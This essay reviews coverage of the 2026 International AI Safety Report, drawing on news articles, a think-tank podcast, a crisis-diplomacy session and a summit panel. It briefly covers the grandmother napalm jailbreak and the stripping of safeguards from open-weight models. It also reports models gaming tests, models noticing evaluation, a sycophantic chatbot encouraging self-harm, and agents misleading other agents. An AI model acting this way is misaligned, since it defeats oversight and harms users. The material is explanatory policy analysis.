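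The heading on cyberattacks is reassuring, but the text cites Anthropic's report that a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding tool against 30 organisations in September 2025. According to Anthropic, the group broke into a handful of them, and the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. On oversight, Milmo explains that models have become better at finding loopholes in tests and at noticing when they are being tested, but that agents cannot yet act alone for long enough to escape human control. On jobs, studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on total employment, while a British study found slower hiring at companies highly exposed to AI, especially for junior roles.

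Milmo's Guardian article covered the risks more fully than the project's own press release did, but it included very little on what developers and governments can do to reduce them. None of its takeaways was about risk management, which fills 50 of the roughly 130 pages in the Report's three chapters. The heading on biological safeguards came closest, but most of the text under it was about the danger. The article did not mention open-weight models or how societies could prepare for AI-related harm.

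The Irish Examiner reprinted Milmo's article as *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, so a count of headlines would include the same text twice.

### Two of the writers in Washington

On 10 February the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held a discussion with Stephen Clare, one of the report's two lead writers, and Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who led the section on technical safeguards. Gregory Allen, a senior adviser at CSIS, hosted the discussion, which CSIS's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026) presents as an episode of his podcast. StationLM's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026) is a machine-made transcript of the discussion.

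Allen asked whether the Report was a government document, given that its secretariat is based in the UK AI Security Institute. Clare answered that the secretariat only handles delivery and that the writers work under contract to Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal. Casper said the writers had no obligation to accept comments from industry or governments, and that a "very prominent AI organization" had failed to get them to change a paragraph it disliked in the opening chapter. This is an insider's account, but it is more specific than the British government's assurance that nobody influenced the content.

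Casper then went through the main safeguards in the order in which developers build a model:

- Before training, developers can remove dangerous documents from the data, such as papers about anthrax.
- After the main training, they can look for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it to respond properly to them. Casper's example was an old trick in which users asked ChatGPT to play a grandmother who used to sing them instructions for making napalm.
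- With "machine unlearning", they can suppress what a model knows about a banned subject. Under one such method, the model produces nonsense whenever the subject comes up.
- Around the finished model, they can place filters that check what users type and what the model answers.

None of these is reliable alone, but together they make the worst failures much rarer. Casper cited the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had once needed minutes to get past a system's protections and now needed ten to twelve hours. Casper also warned that testing tends to underestimate danger, because millions of users may later discover worse behaviour than the testers found.

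These defences work best for closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private. Users can reach such a model only through the developer's service, so they cannot remove its filters without breaking into the system. Casper argued that the tools for closed models are now good enough that many failures result from poor management. In spring 2025, for example, a version of ChatGPT flattered users so much that it encouraged some to harm themselves. In early 2026 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced fake undressed images of thousands of people an hour. Casper thought that neither problem was technically hard to prevent and that xAI had not made prevention a priority.

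Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off the filters around it and train away the safeguards inside it. Casper invited listeners to search Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing such models, for terms like "uncensored", and estimated that they would find about 8,000 models with their safeguards removed. The problem is partly technical, because researchers still do not know how to make an open-weight model resist such changes, and partly one of management, because many developers do not use the protections that exist.

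Casper nonetheless valued open-weight models highly, because they prevent a few companies from controlling all of AI and much safety research depends on them. Casper thought the argument over whether these models are good or bad mattered less than the fact that they are "inevitable" and cross borders.

### China Daily's account of the same session

China Daily, the Chinese state's English-language newspaper, covered the discussion on 14 February. In *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, Xu (2026) called it a seminar and wrote that both the Report and the participants had highlighted an urgent need for stronger international coordination. Little in the transcript supports the claim about coordination. Clare and Casper spoke mainly about capabilities, risks and safeguards, and the closest they came to discussing coordination was Casper's remark that no country can control open-weight models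 even within its own borders. Xu acknowledges near the end of the article that the Report makes no policy recommendations.

Xu also gives prominence to China, which nobody mentions in the transcript. According to the article, the Report attributes 24.2% of notable AI models in 2024 to China. Xu adds that open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI had, in some cases, narrowed the gap with the leading closed models to less than a year. Xu then covers voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies and China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a 2025 document that sorts the risks of AI and sets out countermeasures for each stage of a system's life. Xu presumably collected these details from the Report itself, which has no section on any single country.

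Xu's article does not mention deepfakes, biological weapons, cyberattacks or jobs, which take up most of Milmo's. It therefore also leaves out the hacking campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. More surprisingly, Xu, writing from Washington for a Chinese state newspaper, listed China among the Report's supporters but did not mention that the United States was no longer one of them.

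Xu's most serious error concerns Casper's distinction between closed and open-weight models. In the article, Casper says that closed models have a rich set of safety tools, while the main bottlenecks for open models are risk management and governance. But Casper's point about management was about closed models. The mistake is understandable, because Casper also says "open models" at this point in the transcript. However, the examples that follow are ChatGPT and Grok, which their developers run themselves, and Casper then says that the conclusion for open models is different. Casper restated the distinction clearly at the end.

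The mix-up matters because the Chinese models Xu lists are open-weight. A reader of China Daily could conclude that better management is enough to make them safe, but Casper thought much of the necessary research had yet to be done.

### German, Arabic and Chinese summaries

heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an English translation of a German article, follows the Report's structure more closely than either newspaper. It covers capabilities, all three categories of risk and the difficulty of managing them. Like the Report, heise online names several obstacles. New abilities are hard to predict, researchers do not understand well how models work, and companies have commercial reasons to keep information to themselves. It also covers open-weight models and societal resilience, both of which Milmo left out.

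The article is less careful with its wording. It explains general-purpose AI, which already exists and includes ordinary chatbots, as "general artificial intelligence". Readers may well confuse this phrase with artificial general intelligence, the usual name for a system that would match people at nearly all intellectual work. The phrase may come from the translation. The article also presents as a finding that AI is increasingly impairing people's ability to make informed decisions. In Washington, Clare described the evidence on this as "very early" and said that nobody yet knows the effect of using chatbots for months or years.

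The Arabic site Annabaa took a gentler line, despite titling its article *سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي.. سباق القدرات يتقدم أسرع من أدوات الحوكمة* (roughly, "AI safety: the race for capabilities is moving faster than the tools of governance"). Its summary stresses that the Report calls for neither a halt to AI nor its unrestricted release. It adds that AI can bring large benefits in health, education, research and public services, but will fall short of its potential if people lose trust in it, if it causes widespread harm or if social gaps remain. The Indian minister raised a similar concern about social gaps in the foreword. A timestamp in the name of the article's picture file suggests a date of early July 2026, five months after the launch.

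On 24 February, Liu and Yuan (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*, a short notice in English introducing a longer Chinese-language analysis. They presented the Report in terms of governance and the balance between risks and opportunities, and asked whether the world had become safer in the past year. Like Xu, they did not lead with any particular danger.

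### Research institutes, a government department and law firms

Institutions with someone on the project tended to mention that person first. DFKI, the German research centre, announced that its chief executive, Antonio Krüger, was Germany's representative. It highlighted the growing autonomy of AI agents and the increasing attention that companies and governments pay to managing risk. The Australian industry department's page on the report names Australia's panel member, Liming Zhu of the national science agency CSIRO, and four Australian organisations that contributed. Both are examples of how Britain expects panel members to promote the report in their own countries.

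The Australian page is dated 3 February 2025, a year too early. The first edition came out five days before that date, so someone searching by date could easily mistake one edition for the other.

In Ireland, the Centre for Digital Policy's *2026 International AI Safety Report* (2026) quotes Susan Leavy, a member of the Centre and one of the Report's senior advisers. Her main conclusion was that capabilities are growing rapidly while people hand over mental work to AI and use it for company without understanding the effects. This is closer to Milmo's interest in companions than to the biological and cyber risks emphasised in the press release. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, put the Report on its website. One of its researchers belonged to the writing group, another was a senior adviser, and the organisation reviewed a draft.

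Professional publications emphasized what their readers might need. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, written for security professionals, leads with deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also names the UK AI Security Institute as the publisher, which makes the Report look more like a British government product than Clare's description of the secretariat suggests.

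Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* is a law firm's summary for clients. It covers the Report's three questions and states early on that the Report makes no policy recommendations. This is probably the most useful sentence for a company's lawyers, since it means that the Report creates no new duties. The summary repeats the press release's claim that over 100 experts were authors.

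Other summaries mistakenly presented the Report as advice. The Spanish law firm ECIJA wrote in *Publication of the International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that the Report aims to guide governments and regulators on managing the challenges of AI. IISD, a Canadian institute for sustainable development, made the mistake in the title of *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, and wrote in the text that the Report recommends layering several approaches to risk. heise online likewise wrote that the Report "calls for" stronger critical infrastructure and tools to detect AI-generated content.

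These slips are understandable, because the case for layering safeguards is a finding that most readers will take as advice. But the distinction matters to the governments on the panel, which did not endorse any policy. A headline such as IISD's makes it look as if China, Saudi Arabia and the EU had agreed on a set of solutions, and could make another government more reluctant to lend its name to the next edition.

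### Weak points and the writers' answers

Bengio, Clare and Casper openly discussed several of the Report's limits around the launch. Their answers are stronger on some points than on others.

One doubt about the Report is that it has no section on the concentration of power, although the Indian minister's foreword lists this among the subjects covered. In the launch-day interview with Transformer, Bengio himself said that the media and the public pay too little attention to power. Companies could use AI to create monopolies, and politicians could use it to strengthen their hold on office. The project's general explanation for what it leaves out is that it focuses on emerging risks. This accounts fairly well for the omission of copyright and bias, but it is less convincing for the concentration of power, because the most capable systems are the ones most likely to give a company or a government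 such an advantage.

In Washington, Allen raised a different complaint about balance, suggesting that the public had heard too little about progress in AI safety. Clare, a lead writer, partly agreed. Clare had learned most from the chapter on risk management and found reasons for optimism about technical safeguards, but said dramatic stories of harm had received more attention. Casper objected that the good news applied to closed models. The Guardian's article fits Clare's complaint, since it includes almost nothing on the progress in the risk management chapter.

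The evidence is also thin in places, as the writers admit in StationLM's transcript. Clare said that reliable statistics on deepfakes and AI-generated scams are rare, so the writers had to rely on incidents reported in the media and occasional company reports. Clare also did not know of strong evidence that cyberattacks overall had become much more common or severe. Casper pointed out that a company may have good reasons not to disclose misuse of its product. The one large AI-run attack on record could be an exception, or there could be a hundred undisclosed others.

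Casper and Clare answered that the Report is frank about these gaps. They had searched its roughly 150 pages for words such as "uncertain", "unclear" and "lacking" and found 283, nearly two a page. The count is rough, because the list also included "debate", which does not always signal doubt. But it shows that the writers had not hidden the gaps, even if the press release and news coverage left out many of the caveats. Casper hoped that new reporting laws would give the 2027 edition better data.

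To help policymakers deal with this uncertainty, Clare presented four scenarios for AI up to 2030, which the OECD developed and the Report illustrates with examples from history. Progress could stall, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960, or slow down, as the discovery of antibiotics did. It could continue at a steady rate, like the decades of regular doubling in the power of computer chips, or accelerate, as DNA sequencing did after 2000. Clare considered all four plausible. The scenarios make the uncertainty easier to picture, but they don't narrow a government's choices much if it has to prepare for all of them.

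The Report also goes out of date quickly. In an opinion piece for Transformer in October 2025, members of the team conceded that AI was moving "far too fast for a single annual report". They responded with the two Key Updates. In Washington, Clare also defended the yearly edition as a chance to step back from daily news and form a more coherent view of the year. This is a reasonable defence of the Report as a history of 2025, but less so of its figures on what AI can do, as what happened to Milmo's projection shows.

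The report makes no recommendations. Bengio told Transformer that the technology was still advancing much faster than the means of managing its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". Allen read the remark out and asked the two writers what policymakers should do. Speaking personally, Clare suggested that governments hire or train people who can deal with AI companies on equal terms, pay for better tests, and consider requiring companies to disclose more. Clare also wanted them to prepare for cyberattacks and disruption at work. Most of these measures would produce evidence or make societies more resilient, so governments that disagree about the size of the risks could still adopt them.

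Clare's co-lead, Carina Prunkl, apparently has a similar view. Clare told Allen that Prunkl would be annoyed if nobody pointed out that the evidence dilemma is not strictly a dilemma, because governments can gather more evidence as well as act early or wait. Xu quoted Clare's general remark that policymakers should try to understand the situation better, but left out the specific suggestions that followed.

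## AI Safety Asia's crisis session and launch reception

AI Safety Asia (AISA), a non-profit founded in 2024, was one of four hosts of the Report's launch reception in New Delhi on 18 February, fifteen days after publication. On 17 February, AISA had co-hosted a separate event on "AI crisis diplomacy", its term for what governments should do when an incident involving AI crosses borders. AI Safety Asia (2026) described both events in a single press release on 2 March, so they are easy to mistake for parts of one launch.

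### Two events on two days

| | Crisis session | Launch reception |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 17 February, 11.30 to 12.25 | 18 February |
| Place | A meeting room at Bharat Mandapam, the summit venue | High Commission of Canada |
| Hosts | AISA, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | AISA, the High Commission, the UK AI Security Institute, Mila |
| Speakers | Stuart Russell, Audrey Tang, Yuko Harayama, Wan Sie Lee, Azizjon Azimi | Yoshua Bengio, supported by Carina Prunkl and Stephen Clare |

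The crisis session was on the summit's official programme, but the AI Safety Asia (AISA) registration form, *AI Crisis Diplomacy*, describes it as closed-door and in-person only. Russell, one of the speakers, is a computer scientist at Berkeley who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), which summarises another meeting that week, lists him under the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, so he had ties to both of AISA's partners. Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, was due to join by video. Harayama heads the Tokyo support centre of the Global Partnership on AI, Lee is a director at Singapore's IMDA, which works on AI governance, and Azimi chairs Tajikistan's AI council. Alejandro Reyes, AISA's chief strategy officer, moderated.

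The form also lists Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard, Denmark's tech ambassador, whom the later press release does not name. She may have dropped out.

No recording of the session seems to be public. Tang (2026) published the full text of a speech thanking AISA for the event, and everything else known about the discussion comes from AISA, whose release does not attribute any argument to a particular speaker. Neither the speech nor AISA's account mentions the Report.

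The reception was much more closely tied to the Report, since two of its hosts, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, supply the Report's secretariat. The release gives no attendance figure and quotes none of the three scientists. It summarises the Report and then, without marking the change, presents AISA's own view that "evidence standards, robust evaluations, and credible thresholds" are essential for public trust. Its account of the evidence dilemma also favours action, since it mentions the danger of waiting but not of acting too early.

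The Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes successful visit to Republic of India* (2026) also describes a reception at the High Commission that week, held for more than 150 Indian and Canadian leaders and mostly about business and investment. Bengio attended, and Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, repeated there that Canada intended to work with LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded. The Canadian release gives no date for the reception and does not mention the Report, AISA or the British institute. The two accounts more likely describe different events, because an organiser trying to reach senior officials would be unlikely to leave a minister out of its own press release.

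AISA is also easy to confuse with AI Safety Connect, a different organisation that held its own meeting on 18 February, because the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI co-hosted that meeting as well, according to AI Safety Connect. ANI's *AI Safety Connect convenes 250 global leaders in New Delhi* (2026) reports about 250 participants.

### A fake video

AISA's release gives only a clause to each of the three crises the speakers discussed, and does not record how anyone would have handled them. Five speakers cannot have gone into much detail in 55 minutes. The crises as described are still specific enough to work through.

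In one, a deepfake harms relations between two countries before anyone has checked it. Suppose a video shows the defence minister of country A promising to seize a border town in country B. B's government has to find out whether the minister said it. A's government can check fastest, because the minister's staff know where the minister was that day. But A would probably deny a genuine recording too, so B can't rely on a denial alone. B needs material that its own specialists can examine, such as the original file, footage of the real occasion and the platform's records of the account that first posted the video.

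B's foreign ministry should therefore call A's before commenting in public, and specialists on both sides should exchange files while the diplomats talk. Somebody also has to call the platform. The process is most likely to stall over how much proof is enough. Deepfake detection software can be wrong, and a careful analyst may need a day while B's press and parliament want an answer within the hour.

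Tang offered a partial remedy from Taiwan, where the government sends its text messages from a single short number, 111. Each message shows the agency's name and the last three digits of the recipient's phone number, so that people can tell it from a fraud. A's government could use such a channel to send its own citizens a denial they would know is official. It would help much less with B's citizens, who do not receive A's messages. It also would not prove the video false, because a real leaked recording of a private conversation would not have come through the official channel either.

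### A spreading cyberattack

The next scenario is an AI-enabled cyberattack that cascades from one jurisdiction to another. A good precedent is WannaCry, the malicious software that locked computers for ransom in May 2017. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, examines it as one of three past crises with lessons for AI. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, and some hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them early enough.

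Several people have to check different things in such an attack:

- Engineers at the affected hospitals and companies establish which systems have failed and how the attacker got in.
- National response teams compare these findings to see whether they face the same attack.
- The AI developer searches its records for signs that the attackers used its model.
- Intelligence services try to establish who was behind it.

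Identifying the attacker can wait. An independent researcher stopped WannaCry's spread by the evening by buying a web domain, before the attack was formally attributed to a group linked to North Korea. A victim should call its national team, which then calls its counterparts abroad and the maker of the vulnerable software. If a commercial AI model is involved, the national team also calls the company that can block the attackers' accounts.

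Many of these contacts already exist. Tang proposed a regional "AI crisis liaison network" based on two existing networks, FIRST and APCERT. FIRST is a global network of teams that respond to cyber incidents, and APCERT gives such teams in the Asia-Pacific trusted contacts. Governments could widen the networks' mandates, add AI specialists to them or attach new liaison offices. This was the session's most concrete proposal, and it does not require a new treaty.

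*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) also offers some evidence of where officials have difficulty. It reports on three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe, a research institute, developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila and based them on the Report. Clare, the Report's co-lead, is one of the paper's four authors. In each exercise, fifteen to twenty officials played cabinet members whose government had funded and publicly backed a fictional model called FlowGPT, which criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, the officials also faced an open-weight model with equal abilities and few safeguards.

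The officials lost time debating whether they had a national crisis or a more routine problem, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They depended on what the developer chose to tell them. Acting against the company also meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong product. With the open-weight model, they lost most of the leverage they had in the first round, because no single company's cooperation would end the misuse. International negotiations were too slow to help.

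These were simulations in three wealthy countries that are close allies. Governments with fewer specialists, or with worse relations between them, would probably find the same crisis harder to handle.

### A system spread over three countries

In AISA's third scenario, an autonomous infrastructure system operates in one country, runs on servers in another and affects a third. For example, a power company in country A might manage its grid with an AI agent that runs in a data centre in country B, and the agent might cut off power to customers in country C.

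Country C must first rule out a fault in its own grid. It then needs the agent's instructions and settings, which the company in country A has, and the agent's activity logs, which may be in country B. The model's developer could be in a fourth country. C's energy regulator should call A's, which can order the company to return to manual control, and one of the two regulators should ask the authorities in B to preserve the logs.

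This is the hardest of the three crises because the damage and the power to stop it are in different countries. C has no authority over the company or the data centre. B can switch off the servers, but it suffers no harm itself, and an abrupt shutdown might make the blackout worse. The company in A has legal and commercial reasons to play down the fault. Within each country, the energy regulator, the digital ministry and the cyber agency may each assume that another is responsible. AI Safety Asia raised this problem when it asked who is responsible if "no single ministry appears in charge".

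Tang's liaison network would help C find the right person in B, but technicians in such a network can usually only share information and cannot order a foreign company to stop. For that, the governments would need to agree in advance on who may order a shutdown and under what conditions. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend domestic emergency powers with triggers set in advance, and want developers to build in "kill switches" that pause a system immediately. Neither measure helps C much unless A and B are willing to use it on C's behalf.

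AISA stated that AI does not create entirely new kinds of crisis, but makes existing ones faster and larger. In the scenario, that is mostly true of the video and the cyberattack. Cross-border blackouts are not new either, but fault is harder to assign when an agent acts without anyone's decision. Tang went further than AISA and called AI "a participant" instead of just a tool.

Speed is a weaker argument for a hotline than it was made out to be at the session. Tang contrasted diplomacy, which takes years, with AI crises that unfold in milliseconds, and cited the 2010 flash crash, in which American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. A phone call could not have stopped that crash, because only automatic limits work at such speeds. A liaison network is useful for what people decide in the following hours, such as whether to retaliate, whom to warn and what to tell the public.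 All three scenarios include many of those decisions.

### Two meanings of "verify"

AISA uses the word "verify" for two different tasks. One is to establish what happened in an incident, for instance whether a video is fake or which fault let an attacker in. The other is to check a developer's claims that its model is safe. (Bengio also spoke in New Delhi about verifying that countries keep international agreements, which is a separate problem again.)

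| | Checking an incident | Checking a safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What happened, and who or what caused it? | How likely is this model to do or enable serious harm? |
| When | Within hours or days | Ideally before release |
| Evidence | Logs, files, network traffic | Tests of the model, the developer's documents |
| Who does it | Cyber response teams, investigators, intelligence services | AI safety institutes, outside testers |
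| Main obstacle | Evidence is abroad or in private hands | The developer controls access, and models may notice tests |

The two questions need separate answers because criminals can misuse a model that passed every test, and investigators can reconstruct an attack without learning how often the model would help with other attacks. A government that invests only in testing could still have no one to contact when a fake video appears.

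The tasks do overlap during a crisis. In the European exercises, the officials knew that criminals were using FlowGPT, but Shamir and colleagues found that the officials had no independent way to judge how dangerous the model was. They had to rely on voluntary and possibly biased assessments by its developer. Tests before the crisis would have given them a better basis for deciding whether to restrict the model, but not a conclusive one, because the model might have detected that it was being tested.

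### Joint testing and trust

According to AI Safety Asia, governments already know in principle how to cooperate in a crisis but lack working contact between the people who evaluate AI systems. Joint testing creates such contact. It argues that specialists from two countries who have tested a model together trust each other, and will therefore call each other and compare what they see before a dispute escalates.

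The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, for example, jointly tested whether AI agents could do routine work, such as customer service, without leaking data. Singapore AISI reports that across twelve tasks, agents sometimes did the work correctly but still mishandled data. For such a test, both teams have to agree on what counts as a leak and how to score it. Each team also learns who on the other side is competent and whom to call.

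Past crises give the argument some support. Wilkinson and colleagues found that informal ties between specialists in government and industry probably sped up the response to WannaCry. They also see the international network of AI safety institutes as the best starting point for cross-border response teams, because the institutes already test together and have agreements with leading developers.

But the institutes mainly do research. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, they would need a formal role in crises, more money and closer contact with political leaders before they could coordinate a response. A tester who knows how to measure data leaks may have no right to see the logs of an attack or to speak for the government. In the case of the fake video, ministers would decide whether to retaliate, and they may never have met the testers.

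It is also unclear whether joint testing causes trust or follows from it, since countries tend to test together when they already get on well. The most dangerous calls would be between rivals, who are the least likely to share models and methods. Wilkinson and colleagues accept this limit when they suggest starting with allied countries that already share intelligence. Tang said that a liaison network "does not require political alignment", only technical trust. That may be true for warnings about malicious software, which every country wants to keep out, but it is harder to believe when one government suspects the other of sending the software.

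AISA gives no example of a crisis in which joint testing was decisive. Its argument is plausible for cyberattacks, where the specialists can do much of the work themselves, and weaker for the other two scenarios. Tang's plan to start from the cyber response networks seems better suited to incidents, because the networks' members already handle emergencies. Testers could then join as advisers on the model.

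### Aircraft, reactors, medicines and pandemics

The session also challenged the common argument that AI changes too quickly to regulate. AISA answers that governments regulate aviation, nuclear energy and medicines by setting an acceptable level of risk and requiring evidence that a product meets it. It wants the same for AI, along with rules that make companies liable for harm.

This is a good reply to the argument about speed. If the developer must supply the evidence, the regulator does not have to foresee every new model, and a company that develops faster has to produce evidence faster. The comparison also puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has the information.

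It is less helpful on what the evidence should be. Doctors can test a medicine for a stated use, at a set dose, in a defined group of patients. Investigators can usually tell when an aircraft has failed, and they can calculate the failure rate from decades of flights. A general-purpose model has no single use, its abilities are uneven, and there is no agreed unit for acceptable risk. A regulator that finds a fault can ground an aircraft or recall a medicine, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

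All three industries are comparisons for checking safety claims before a technology is used. Only nuclear power offers much guidance on what to do on the day of a crisis, and its history is mixed. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 with producing binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked. Negotiators could move quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed. So AISA is right that institutions have to be in place before an emergency, but the main rules on nuclear safety came only after Chernobyl.

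Pandemic response is AISA's weakest comparison. AISA cites it, alongside cybersecurity, to show that coordination across borders is possible, but Wilkinson and colleagues studied COVID-19 as an example of failure. The World Health Organization declared an emergency but could not enforce anything, governments acted separately, and the dispute over the origin of the virus became a fight over blame. Medical teams did work across borders, which supports AISA's modest claim, but the world's preparation for COVID-19 would be a poor model for governments preparing for an AI crisis.

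Cybersecurity is only somewhat better. After the WannaCry attack, Britain centralised its response to cyber crises. Internationally, the attack helped clarify that hospitals should not be attacked, but it led to few new arrangements because no institution had jurisdiction or a plan.

Wilkinson and colleagues use these cases and the financial crisis of 2007–08 to derive conditions under which a crisis tends to produce lasting cooperation. The crisis should hurt all the major powers about equally and have clear causes, institutions should be ready to act, and somebody should have the authority to decide. AISA's cyberattack scenario comes closest to meeting these conditions. The deepfake sets two countries against each other from the start, and in the infrastructure case most of the harm falls on one country while the others have little to gain from admitting fault. Those two crises are therefore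 less likely than the cyberattack to lead to agreements, so it is more important to have agreements in place before they happen.

### What AISA planned and what followed

AI Safety Asia (AISA) set out its aims before the summit in a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where projects ask for donations. It wanted to go beyond principles and get governments to work on practical arrangements for AI crises. It requested $60,000: $30,000 for staff and contractors, $27,500 for activities and $2,500 for overheads.

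The money was to pay for the session, two or three closed-door follow-up calls with interested governments or institutions, and a private two-to-four-page memo for attendees. Success meant that AISA would be developing three or four concrete proposals with governments or institutions, and that a senior decision-maker would support at least one of them. AISA would then coordinate the work itself or hand it to somebody better placed.

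If it received about $100,000, AISA would also help run the launch reception. The Canadian High Commission was covering the venue and basic logistics, so the extra $40,000 or so would pay for AISA's staff time and travel. The proposal presents the reception mainly as a way to meet more senior Asian officials and improve the follow-up to the crisis session. If the officials came, using a scientific review to make these contacts may be more useful than issuing another press release.

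It is hard to tell whether they did. The proposal was for a "ministerial-level" session, but none of the speakers AISA names was a serving minister. Ministers may have been in the audience. AISA held another session with the bank JP Morgan Chase on 20 February, which its press release does not mention. The registration form for that session, AI Safety Asia's *Trusted AI at Scale*, does list a minister of state from the Maldives.

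AISA's release does not mention any proposal, any government that asked for a call, or the memo. The release came out on 2 March, one day before the memo was due under the plan's limit of ten working days, so it was early for results. There seems to be no public record of results since then either, but the memo and calls were meant to be private, so they could have succeeded without the public knowing. AISA has turned private discussions into public work before. Brookings' *AI Safety Governance, The Southeast Asian Way* based some of its recommendations for eleven countries on six roundtables that AISA organised.

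The release does claim one broader result, that the two events showed the debate moving from whether to govern AI to how. The events are weak evidence of such a change, because AISA and its partners chose the speakers, and people who accept an invitation to discuss AI crisis diplomacy mostly agree already that governments should do something. Shamir and colleagues published the problems officials ran into during the European exercises, and AISA could do the same for its three scenarios without quoting any participants.

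## Ministers and scientists discuss the report at the summit

Two days after the launch reception at the Canadian High Commission, Bengio presented the Report at the summit. The session ran from 10 to 11 a.m. on 20 February 2026 and continued as a panel with three guests: Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information; Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study and a former White House science official under Joe Biden; and Adam Beaumont, director of the UK AI Security Institute. Lee Tiedrich of the University of Maryland moderated.

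Nelson and Tiedrich had been senior advisers to the Report, and Beaumont's institute houses its secretariat, so Teo was the only outsider on stage. None of them disputed the Report's findings. The session is mainly useful as a record of what people close to the Report wanted governments to do with it.

The fullest record of the discussion is Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), a machine-generated transcript that renders "agentic AI" as "genetic AI" and sometimes attributes one speaker's words to another. The main quotations are probably accurate, since they also appear in a press account, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*. The summary above the transcript is less reliable. It credits Beaumont with comparing AI testers to accounting auditors, but Tiedrich made the comparison in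 a question to the whole panel.

The release announcing the International AI Safety Report said the findings would inform discussions at the summit, and in this session they did, mainly by providing the topics.

### Agents and jagged capabilities

Tiedrich asked Bengio what had changed most since 2025, and Bengio named AI agents. "Having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight," he said. A person who uses a chatbot reads each answer and decides what to do with it, but an agent may work for hours or days with passwords and internet access while nobody checks every step. An agent that misreads an invoice could send the wrong payment if it has the company's bank login.

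Bengio thought the technology needed to become much more reliable before companies could deploy it safely. He also expected businesses and users to hold back at some point because they would not trust agents with their credentials. But Beaumont said that at the start of the year people had been very willing to give up their keys and passwords to enjoy an agent's autonomy, so customers' caution seems a poor substitute for safeguards.

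Agents have also begun to interact with one another, which Bengio called "a bit concerning", though he gave no example and said it was early days. Teo added that AI systems can themselves be targets of cyberattacks, and that the risk can easily get out of control when several agents work together. An attacker who takes over one agent may be able to use it to mislead the others.

Bengio said that the public and the media should stop imagining an "AGI moment", a single point at which AI reaches human level, because AI capabilities are jagged. A model can already be dangerous at one skill while very weak at another, so anyone waiting for general human-level ability could miss the danger. He wanted scientists to assess risk skill by skill, and also to assess intention, meaning whether a system pursues goals that conflict with its instructions. Ability alone matters a great deal when a criminal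 is using the model, but intention matters more when an agent acts with little supervision.

This is a strong argument, and testing skills separately would also help ordinary companies, which need to know whether a model is good at a particular job. But a cyberattack requires many skills in sequence, and a model that fails at one of them may never complete the attack, however good it is at the rest. Evaluators therefore also need tests of whole tasks. Beaumont said the institute had begun to use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into, as well as the separate puzzles of hacking competitions.

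### Aircraft, sofas and false promises

Teo said that a small country that builds few leading models should still care about their safety, and compared AI to aviation. Singapore does not make aircraft, but it has a large airport, so it has to care about how others build and maintain planes and how it manages air traffic. Similarly, Teo said, if Singapore wants its region to adopt AI widely, it has to take an interest in the risks.

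At another session that afternoon, which Digital Watch also transcribed, she gave a more detailed example. An Airbus A380 disturbs the air so much that the next aircraft has to wait to take off. A minister cannot guess the safe distance, so specialists have to do research, run tests and simulations, and check that the answer still holds in a tropical thunderstorm. Airlines also have difficulties if each country chooses a different distance, so governments need compatible standards.

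The comparison is good in that a country can set rules for using a technology it does not make. It is weaker on enforcement, because Singapore decides which planes may land there, but its residents can download an open-weight model from anywhere.

Teo added a warning to the usual objection that badly aimed rules slow innovation. She said they can also give citizens "a false promise", because people believe the government has protected them when it has not.

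Teo's example of a well-targeted rule was a law Singapore introduced in 2025 on harmful images, many of which target women and children. Online services had argued that they were not responsible for making the images. The law requires a service to remove such an image once it has been told about it. This duty is narrow and fairly easy to check. But it applies only after someone has posted the image and someone else has reported it, so by Teo's standard a government should not present it as general protection from deepfakes.

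Teo compared buying AI to buying a sofa from IKEA. The company tells customers that it has tested the sofa, perhaps by having something jump on it 25,000 times, so parents do not have to repeat the test at home. Small firms likewise cannot test the AI tools they buy. Teo thought policymakers should look for the right points at which to make safety requirements mandatory. She also mentioned insurance schemes, an idea discussed at Davos, as a way to give developers better incentives. An insurer that has to pay for accidents will charge a careless developer more, if the developer is legally liable and the insurer has enough data to estimate the losses.

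Some AI models, unlike a sofa, behave differently when they are being tested. Teo accepted that reliable assurance was still some way off, but preferred imperfect testing tools to none. This is in slight tension with her warning about false promises, since a weak test with an official label could amount to one. Testers could avoid this by stating exactly what they tested, just as IKEA's promise, as Teo described it, covers up to 25,000 jumps on a sofa.

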